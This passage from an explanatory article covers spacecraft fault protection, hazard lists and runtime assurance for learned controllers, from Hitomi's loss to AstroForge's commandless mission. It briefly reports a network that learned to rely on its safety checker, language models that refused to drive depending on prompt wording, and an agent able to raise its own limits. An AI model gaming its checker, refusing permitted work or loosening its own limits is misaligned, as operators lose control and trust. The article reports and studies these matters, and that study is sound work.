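| 03:22 | Hitomi is due to finish turning towards a new target |
| 04:10 | The satellite wrongly calculates that it is rotating, and starts a real rotation to cancel the imaginary one |
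| 05:49–10:04 | Telemetry from three ground contacts shows the wrong orientation |
| About 10:06–10:10 | The reaction wheels reach their limit, and Hitomi switches to a safe mode that uses thrusters |
| About 10:37 | The satellite breaks up |

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their errors with a star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. After each turn, the software restarted this correction, and its estimate of the gyroscopes' error became too large. Normally the star tracker's readings soon brought the estimate down. This time the tracker probably stopped providing readings while the estimate was still too large, which left a false rotation of 21.7° an hour in the calculation.

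The star tracker soon recovered, but by then its readings differed from the software's estimate by more than 1°. The designers expected occasional noise from the tracker, so they had the software reject such readings. It therefore kept the wrong estimate and discarded the correct measurement.

A sun sensor could have revealed the problem, since the solar panels were turning away from the sun. The designers had left it out of the fault check because its accurate field of view, 20°, was narrower than the 30° range in which Hitomi normally pointed. They feared it would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations. They had also discussed an automatic alarm for rejected star tracker data, but left the job to operators and did not explain the procedure well enough.

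At this point the satellite was turning only once every 16 or 17 hours. This would have drained its power over time but could not have torn anything off. According to JAXA, the solar panels would break at about 150° per second.

Incorrect thruster settings turned the fault into the loss of the satellite. In February, Hitomi had extended a long boom, which changed how its mass was distributed, so a support company calculated new thruster settings. An operator had to convert some negative numbers to positive ones before entering them, but did not know this, and the tools had no manual. The satellite received the settings on 28 February without anyone having checked them in the simulator, and nobody noticed the error for almost four weeks. When safe mode fired the thrusters to stop the rotation, they sped it up instead.

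Hitomi's designers had partly foreseen the original fault, but the protective response made it worse. A hazard list for Hitomi would have needed to include safe mode itself.

Only Schiaparelli is a clear case of a hazard missing from the list. In the other two failures, people knew about important parts of the danger but did not turn that knowledge into working safeguards. Three failures cannot show how often hazard lists work, because hazards that safeguards prevent do not lead to inquiries. But they do suggest that engineers should put as much effort into making the software guard against known hazards as into finding new ones.

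### Estimating how many hazards remain unseen

A team cannot prove that its list is complete, but it can try to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two teams analyse the same spacecraft separately. Team A lists 20 hazards, team B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 15 must be half of 30. In general:

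estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 5 unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 36 hazards in total, so from none to about 11 might remain unseen.

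The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely, because separate teams, like separately written programs, tend to miss the same difficult cases. This invented example has 120 hazards, some obvious and some obscure:

| Kind of hazard | Number | Chance that each team finds it | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
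| Obvious | 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | – | 20 | 6 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 6, or about 67 hazards. The teams have found 34 between them, so they would expect about 33 more, but 86 remain. The estimate is too low because the obvious hazards increase the overlap, and a larger overlap makes the estimate smaller.

A hazard that neither team could find would not affect the estimate. If both teams wrongly believed that Schiaparelli's flag lasted 15 milliseconds, they could miss the resulting danger and still agree closely about the other hazards.

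In the HTV comparison, the fault tree contained 5 kinds of cause, and STPA found those 5 and 8 more. The formula gives a total of 5 × 13 / 5 = 13, which implies that the two analyses found every kind of cause. This result is misleading because the formula assumes independent analyses, and these two were not independent.

The estimate can also be far too high if, for example, one team studies power and the other studies guidance, because their lists will barely overlap. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one hazard, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing hazards are. Capture–recapture is most useful as a warning. When two teams with the same task get a high estimate, they have good reason to keep looking, though a low estimate is weak evidence that they can stop.

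### Guarding dangerous states instead of listing causes

Engineers can't list every cause of a hazard, but they can avoid much of the problem by monitoring for dangerous states. EO-1's fault protection, for example, could respond to an open cover near the sun whatever had caused it. The list of states can be short: too hot, too little power, spinning too fast, facing the wrong way, or out of contact. When the spacecraft enters one of them, it falls back to safe mode.

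Similar checks might have helped in all three losses. The last two rows below follow recommendations in the official reports, and the first is a suggestion based on the lander's design:

| Spacecraft | What the software could have checked | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | It has recorded a touchdown, but the radar shows 40 metres | Keep the engines running and discard the record |
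| Schiaparelli | Its calculated altitude is negative | Reject the orientation estimate |
| Hitomi | A wide-angle sun sensor shows the sun more than 30° from its expected direction | Reset the estimate and use the wheels to face the sun |

None of these checks requires knowing why the error occurred. Tolker-Nielsen also recommends checking for impossible changes, such as a fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second.

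A monitor still needs a trustworthy measurement. Hitomi checked its angle to the sun, but it calculated the angle from the same wrong estimate that had caused the rotation, so the check could not detect the dangerous state it was meant to catch. The list of dangerous states may also be incomplete, although a spacecraft has far fewer dangerous states than ways to reach them.

### When safe mode is unavailable or dangerous

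A satellite in a stable orbit can usually stop work and wait, but a lander cannot pause its descent. Schiaparelli was due to reach the ground less than three minutes after its parachute opened. Its designers had a sensible reason to use the radar despite the disagreement, since rejecting it would also have meant a crash.

In such a phase, the spacecraft needs another way to complete the phase. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli might still have landed after its orientation error. The radar could have helped it work out which way was down, and a backup mode could have used that result to land. Engineers have to design and test such a mode for each critical phase, so they must again ask what could go wrong in that phase.

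Safe mode also has hazards. The SOHO solar observatory lost contact with Earth in June 1998 after a series of errors, some made while operators were recovering it from an emergency mode. Leveson reports that earlier successful recoveries had made the team overconfident. The team had also put off a review of its software and procedures after two previous emergencies. It took four months to restore communication.

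A trigger that fires easily can therefore do more harm than interrupting a few observations, while one that fires less easily may act too late. Hitomi's designers tried to avoid unnecessary safe modes and removed the check that could have saved the spacecraft. A gentler first response might have worked better. JAXA suggests that switching earlier to a safe mode that used the reaction wheels would have reset the false estimate and avoided using the thrusters.

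### Keeping a damaged spacecraft working

Researchers are developing fault protection meant to identify the fault and carry on with whatever still works. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft with spare sensors and spare devices for turning itself. Most current systems are designed to tolerate a single fault, but the simulation can introduce several at once.

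A program called MONSID compares the spacecraft's measurements with a model of how its components behave when they work properly. If the two conflict, MONSID ignores one component's part of the model at a time and checks whether the conflict disappears, a method called constraint suspension. Another program then checks whether enough working components remain to control the spacecraft and, if so, keeps it operating with reduced performance.

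Suppose a satellite's gyroscopes indicate that it has not moved, while its star tracker and sun sensor both indicate a turn of 40°. The gyroscopes are the likely source of the error, because ignoring them removes the conflict and ignoring either of the other sensors does not. With only two measurements, ignoring either one would remove the conflict, so the program would need some other fact to choose between them. Schiaparelli's program could have used the fact that a lander still above the ground cannot be at a negative altitude.

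Fesq and colleagues show that the approach can keep a simulated spacecraft under control after several faults. They expect it to reduce testing and recovery time, but they have not yet shown this in flight.

The method is promising for unlisted hazards because it needs a model of normal behaviour rather than a list of faults. But engineers can also model normal behaviour incorrectly. If they had given the program a model in which Schiaparelli's flag lasted 15 milliseconds, it might have diagnosed a fault in the rotation sensor, which was working as built, and switched to a spare whose flag behaved the same way.

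## What changes when the agent is a learned model?

A reviewer of EO-1's agent could look for Hyperion's 19-minute limit in CASPER's model. A neural network has no line that states such a limit. It computes commands from measurements using a large set of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs score well.

Nobody can review even a small neural network by reading its weights. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub train one to schedule a satellite's images. It has two layers of 512 units, with 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights between those layers alone. The satellite must never run its battery flat, but no single weight is a battery limit that a power engineer could check.

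A learned model is also harder to repair. Engineers fixed EO-1's faulty voltage check by deleting one constraint. To correct a neural network, they usually have to retrain it, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. They then have to repeat all the tests, including those for hazards in the table that the fault did not affect.

### What stays in the hazard table

A hazard table describes states of the spacecraft, so most of it survives the change. An open cover near the sun is dangerous whichever program commanded the turn. For EO-1's sun-exposure risk, the entries might change like this:

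| Layer | EO-1's agent | A learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Check where the satellite points whenever the covers are open | The same |
| Planner | A readable rule: turn only while the covers are closed | No readable rule; record how often the network broke the rule in tests |
| Executive | Block any turn while a cover is open | The same, in code that engineers write and review separately from the network |
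| Flight software | Enter safe mode if the covers are open near the sun | The same |

The planner's entry becomes a test result, which covers only the tested situations, so the other layers matter more than they did on EO-1.

Researchers can sometimes prove a property of the network itself. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Stanford that aimed to prove a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, for a network that docks a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions. The programme relies mainly on a separate checker for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

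### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance places that checker between the controller and the equipment. The checker tests each command against the spacecraft's current state and lets safe commands through. EO-1's executive, SCL, did a simple version of this when it blocked the satellite from turning while a cover was open.

Blocking a command is not always safe. If a spacecraft is approaching a space station, blocking a thruster command could leave it with no braking. The checker therefore needs a safe alternative to the blocked command. It can switch to a simple backup controller, or act as a filter and change the command only as much as safety requires.

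A **control barrier function** tells the filter how much to change. Engineers choose a function h that measures the safety margin, and define the safe set as every state x for which

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The symbols mean:

- **x** is the state of the spacecraft, such as its distance from the target and its speed.
- **h(x)** is the margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
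- **dh/dt** is the rate at which the margin changes, which depends on the command.
- **α** is an increasing function that engineers choose, with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

The margin can shrink quickly far from the edge, where α(h) is large, but cannot shrink at all at the edge, where α(h) is zero. With α(h) = γh, a margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it can approach zero but never cross it. This holds only if the spacecraft always has a command available that meets the condition.

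### A docking example

Suppose a spacecraft approaches its target in a straight line. It is d metres away, closing at v metres per second, and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, so a natural margin is

h = d − v²/2a

With a = 0.02 m/s² and the target 50 m away:

| Closing speed | Stopping distance | h | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 25 m | 25 | Yes |
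| 1.5 m/s | 56.25 m | −6.25 | No |

At 1.5 m/s and 50 m from the target, the spacecraft would still reach the target at 0.5 m/s even if it immediately braked fully. The highest safe speed at that distance is about 1.41 m/s.

To find out which commands the filter allows, let u be the braking that the controller commands. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v + vu/a

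Putting this into the condition, with α(h) = γh, and solving for u gives

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

With γ = 0.02 per second, the spacecraft at 50 m and 1 m/s has to brake at 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01 m/s² or more. If the network commands it to coast, the filter raises the braking to 0.01 m/s², but it does not change a command to brake at 0.015 m/s².

γ determines how early the filter intervenes. At this point, doubling it to 0.04 would allow the spacecraft to coast and brake harder later, while halving it to 0.01 would already require braking of 0.015. For any γ, the filter requires full braking once h reaches zero.

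At 1.5 m/s, the required acceleration from the formula is about 0.0217 m/s², more than the thrusters can deliver. The filter therefore has to be running before the spacecraft becomes unsafe.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The filter protects the spacecraft only if the numbers it uses are right. Suppose the craft is closing at 1.3 m/s and its range sensor reads 50 m when the true distance is 40 m. The filter calculates a margin of 7.75 m, but the real margin is −2.25 m. Even if the 50 m reading is correct, a weak thruster that can slow the craft at only 0.015 m/s² leaves a real margin of about −6.3 m at the same speed.

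Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by using pessimistic values. If the distance could be wrong by 2 m, the speed by 0.05 m/s and the braking by 10%, the margin at 50 m and 1 m/s becomes

48 − 1.05² / (2 × 0.018) ≈ 17.4 m

instead of 25 m. The spacecraft approaches more slowly as a result. No reasonable allowance would have covered Schiaparelli's 165° error, and a checker that shares the network's estimate will accept the same error.

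The formula also assumes straight-line motion and continuous checking. In orbit, two nearby spacecraft drift relative to each other even when neither fires a thruster, so a real filter needs a model of that motion. If the computer checks once a second, the craft in the example can travel a metre between checks. Finally, h covers only the hazard it was written for.

### The Air Force's inspection satellites

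Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) was a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It built runtime assurance around neural networks for a hypothetical mission in which small satellites fly around another satellite to inspect it. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts the network's weights to raise it.

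Hobbs and colleagues give the operator a supervising role:

1. Before the mission, engineers train networks with different behaviour, and the operator selects one.
2. The operator sets the safety limits in the checker.
3. The network outputs a desired action.
4. The checker passes the action on or changes it to a safe one.
5. The operator's display shows both the desired action and the one the satellite took.
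6. If the result is unacceptable, the operator can send scripted commands that override the network.

The display in step 5 could also provide a count of near misses, which the EO-1 and Remote Agent accounts lack. Step 2 needs its own row in the hazard table, because an operator who enters the wrong limit weakens the checker itself. Nobody tested Hitomi's thruster settings before they were uploaded, and operators should at least run a changed safety limit in the simulator first.

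The checker enforces 14 constraints at once, on motion, power, temperature and the satellite's position relative to other objects. It enforces most with barrier functions. For limits on fuel use, which do not fit that form, it switches controllers, presumably because no command can restore spent fuel. Constraints can also conflict. A satellite with a thruster on one side has to turn before it can brake, and the turn may point its solar panels away from the sun when the battery is low. Engineers have to decide beforehand which constraint to relax.

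In one of the programme's experiments, a network trained with the checker running could come to depend on it, entering risky states and relying on the checker to get out of them. The team could discourage this by deducting points whenever the checker intervened. A network that depends on its checker is a poor second safeguard because it fails whenever the checker does.

In another study, three simulated satellites travelled between 20 inspection points. When a route had waypoints less than 250 m apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross, a collision was almost certain. An agent can score well on average and still fail in this way, which is a good reason to check for collisions separately.

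The team ran its software on a laboratory testbed where drones stand in for satellites, and measured how fast the software ran on spacecraft processors. The team left studies of the operator's display for later. The evidence for the design therefore comes from simulation and laboratory tests, though the same laboratory has since tried a neural network in orbit.

### Shields for a satellite that schedules its own images

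A shield applies the same idea to a choice between whole activities. The simulated satellite in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's study chooses from 35 actions: charging its battery, sending data to the ground, slowing its reaction wheels, or photographing any of the next 32 targets. Its battery must stay above empty and its wheels must stay below a maximum speed. Breaking either rule ends the mission.

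The network outputs an action, and the shield checks it. If the action would lead to an unsafe state, the shield substitutes the one most likely to return the satellite to safety. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub compared four shields, including three from earlier work by Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian that look ahead in different ways:

- A **one-step** shield allows any action that leads to a safe state.
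- A **two-step** shield also requires that the new state offer a further safe action.
- A **Q-optimal** shield estimates the probability of staying safe if the satellite takes the action and then follows the safest possible strategy. It allows only actions above a chosen probability.

Suppose the battery is at 6% just before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. Taking one more image would leave 2%, so the one-step shield allows it. But every action in the shadow uses more than 2%, so the battery would then run out whatever the satellite did. The two-step shield rejects the image, though it could still miss a similar problem three steps ahead.

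The networks trained on three-orbit missions (less than five hours) and then ran 90-orbit missions (about six days). Shielded satellites collected reward more slowly but earned more in total because they survived longer. As a hypothetical example, a satellite that earns 10 points per orbit and fails after 20 orbits collects 200 points, while one that earns 8 points per orbit for all 90 orbits collects 720.

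The study also included a greedy network, trained with so much battery and wheel capacity that it never had to learn to stay within limits. Networks that had learned the limits could outperform it even when all of them had shields, especially when targets were close together. Both this and the Air Force result show that a checker works better with a controller that seldom needs correcting.

The guarantee applies only to a simulated satellite that observes its own battery, wheels and orientation perfectly, which no real satellite does. The shields cover only battery and wheel speed, so they would not stop an instrument from overheating or facing the sun. The published settings also give the battery a capacity of 160 watt-seconds, which would run the satellite's 20-watt base load for eight seconds. This is probably a misprint for watt-hours, which would give a plausible eight hours, but a shield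 built with the wrong unit would make the wrong decisions.

### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

In the best-known use of a language model on a space mission, the model ran on the ground. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m across Mars along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose these waypoints.

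Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on its route.

People then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, pictures from the rover's cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did. Claude had not seen those pictures, and the drivers adjusted the route. According to JPL's summary, the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but this is true only of the first draft.

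People could therefore test the exact commands in Perseverance's plan before the rover received them, a kind of check that was not available for EO-1's agent. The reviewers also had information that the model lacked, which made them a more independent safeguard. The rover's older onboard navigation software still steered around obstacles between waypoints.

Two successful drives provide little evidence of how often such a route would be dangerous, but they suggest that a model can save work at an acceptable risk when people and a simulator check its output. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect to halve their planning time. Ten months later, the team was still only exploring the use of generative AI to propose routes, according to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* by Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations.

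Engineers can also limit a learned model to one part of the job. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses records from about 500 Martian days and 45 km of Perseverance's driving to train a model that estimates how hard terrain is to cross. The rover's existing planner rates terrain by its shape, which can miss ground where the wheels slip. In tests on a similar rover on Earth, that planner used the model's estimates but still chose the path. Engineers can review the planner's rules as before, but they need a new entry in the hazard list for terrain that the model wrongly rates as easy to cross.

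### Language models that issue commands live

A language model in direct control would add hazards, such as delay. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. Each model received camera images and sent steering and speed commands, and the car could keep moving while the model computed its next command. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. No other attempt by any model got past the halfway point.

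In the docking example, a spacecraft closing at 1 m/s from 50 m has a margin of 25 m. If the craft coasts while a model produces a command, the margin falls to 5 m after 20 seconds and to −5 m after 30 seconds.

Ramabadran and colleagues also found that the wording of the task and the format of the tools' output affected whether a model would drive or refuse. On a satellite, a refusal after the covers had opened would count as a "not given" command in STPA, as would a crash or a lost message.

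Conditions in a car park are very different from those in orbit, and a few attempts per model are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the test does suggest some entries for a hazard table. The interface could accept only listed commands with values in an allowed range, and a timer could switch control to a simple backup if no valid command arrived in time. The model on YAM-9 searches images, which is a much easier task.

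### AstroForge's plan to stop sending commands

AstroForge, a US company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to go further than any of these projects. Its AI model, Solo, monitors about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* quotes the company as saying that Solo builds on its existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physics. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports that in 2027 a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 is to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket. It will still send data to Earth and will operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the sun.

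Before that, Solo is due to fly on DeepSpace-2, a 200 kg spacecraft bound for an asteroid. It will analyse live data and propose decisions, but engineers will stay in control. This resembles EO-1's simulated deletion of images and has a similar limit. When Solo's proposal differs from what the engineers do, nobody will see what Solo's choice would have led to. The trial will also test Solo only on faults that happen to occur.

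DeepSpace-2 had not launched by mid-November 2026. It is due to travel with Intuitive Machines' lunar mission IM-3, and *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in October that IM-3 had slipped into 2027. IM-3's schedule is tied to a satellite, which the company's chief executive expects to launch in March or April, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). Autonomy-1 is to fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket, targeted for early 2027 (Dinner, 2026, *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*). If both dates hold, Autonomy-1 could launch before DeepSpace-2, the trial meant to prepare for it. AstroForge would then have to choose between waiting and flying Solo with authority for the first time.

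### What happens to the operations row

In EO-1's hazard table, the operations row listed checks that people made. Without ground commands, people can still read the telemetry from Autonomy-1, but they can no longer act on it. Everything in the row has to happen before launch or move on board:

| What people could do on earlier missions | What a mission without commands needs instead |
|---|---|
| Switch on a transmitter after launch | A start-up sequence that does it automatically |
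| Start a downlink by hand when the agent fails to | An onboard timer or backup that starts it |
| Block the agent's commands | A checker that can shut the agent out, and a controller to take over |
| Bring the spacecraft out of safe mode | A tested automatic way out |
| Correct the software | No equivalent; an error stays for the whole mission |

The first entry comes from AstroForge's Odin spacecraft, which failed in 2025. Its start-up sequence did not switch on the radio's power amplifier. AstroForge knew this before launch and planned to switch the amplifier on by command, without which it would receive no telemetry. On a mission that takes no commands, the same sequence would mean the ground never received any telemetry. Engineers could search for such gaps by listing every command controllers sent on earlier missions, including routine ones, and finding an onboard replacement for each.

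Conventional software can already do much of the work, as DeepSpace-2's design shows. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes two radiation-hardened controllers that manage power, heat and the radios, and can restart the more powerful flight computers. When power runs very low, the spacecraft switches off everything it does not need to survive. Once it recharges enough, it moves to safe mode and points its panels at the sun.

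Some faults are still left for a person to resolve. Gialich writes that a spacecraft losing power should keep its radios on so that engineers have a chance to diagnose the problem and send a command to fix it. If Autonomy-1 carries an emergency command receiver, it keeps that safeguard, and AstroForge would lose only the claim to have flown without help by using it. If it has no such receiver, or AstroForge decides never to use it, safe mode only delays the loss of the spacecraft unless the software can fix the fault itself.

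### Bounded control and unfamiliar faults

Supporters of onboard control cite distance and cost. At DeepSpace-2's maximum range of 20 million km, a round-trip signal takes more than two minutes, and the radio sends about 1,000 bits a second. If each of 2,500 sensors produced a 16-bit reading, sending one full set would take 40 seconds. AstroForge argues that specialist ground teams and expensive ground stations will not scale as the number of spacecraft grows. According to Clubic, about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts on OSIRIS-REx, the NASA mission that brought back a sample of the asteroid Bennu.

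Researchers who work on guarantees make a more limited case. A team at Stanford (2025) tested a "warm start" system on the International Space Station, in which a learned model supplies a first guess for a conventional program to refine. Banerjee, a member of the team, argues that autonomy with built-in guarantees is essential because people will not always be able to steer robots from the ground as missions become more frequent and distant. The system's new readiness rating, which Stanford describes as a sign of low risk, measures how far engineers have tested a technology. The rating helps, but it does not replace a hazard analysis for the next mission.

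The case for keeping people involved rests on faults that nobody anticipated when training the model or writing its limits. OSIRIS-REx is a good example, although its team was not arguing about AI. *NASA closes the book on epic OSIRIS-REx asteroid-sampling mission* recounts that scientists expected a smooth surface on Bennu but found boulders and no obvious place to collect a sample. Later, the collector picked up so much material that its lid jammed partly open and the sample began to escape, so the team quickly stowed the collector in the return capsule. This shows that people could solve such problems, but it doesn't show that software never could. Hobbs and colleagues, however, also warn that networks trained in advance may fail when conditions differ from those in training, which is why part of their programme works on controllers that adapt in flight.

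The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A barrier function or a shield can keep a learned controller within limits that engineers have already set, and the simulations support using one where those limits are few, the sensors are good and a backup exists. But an unfamiliar fault may require someone to change the limits. Verma describes people raising Perseverance's tilt limit after running simulations. A learned agent that could raise such a limit by itself would no longer be bound by it, but if the agent could not, a spacecraft with no ground commands would have to keep the limits it had at launch.
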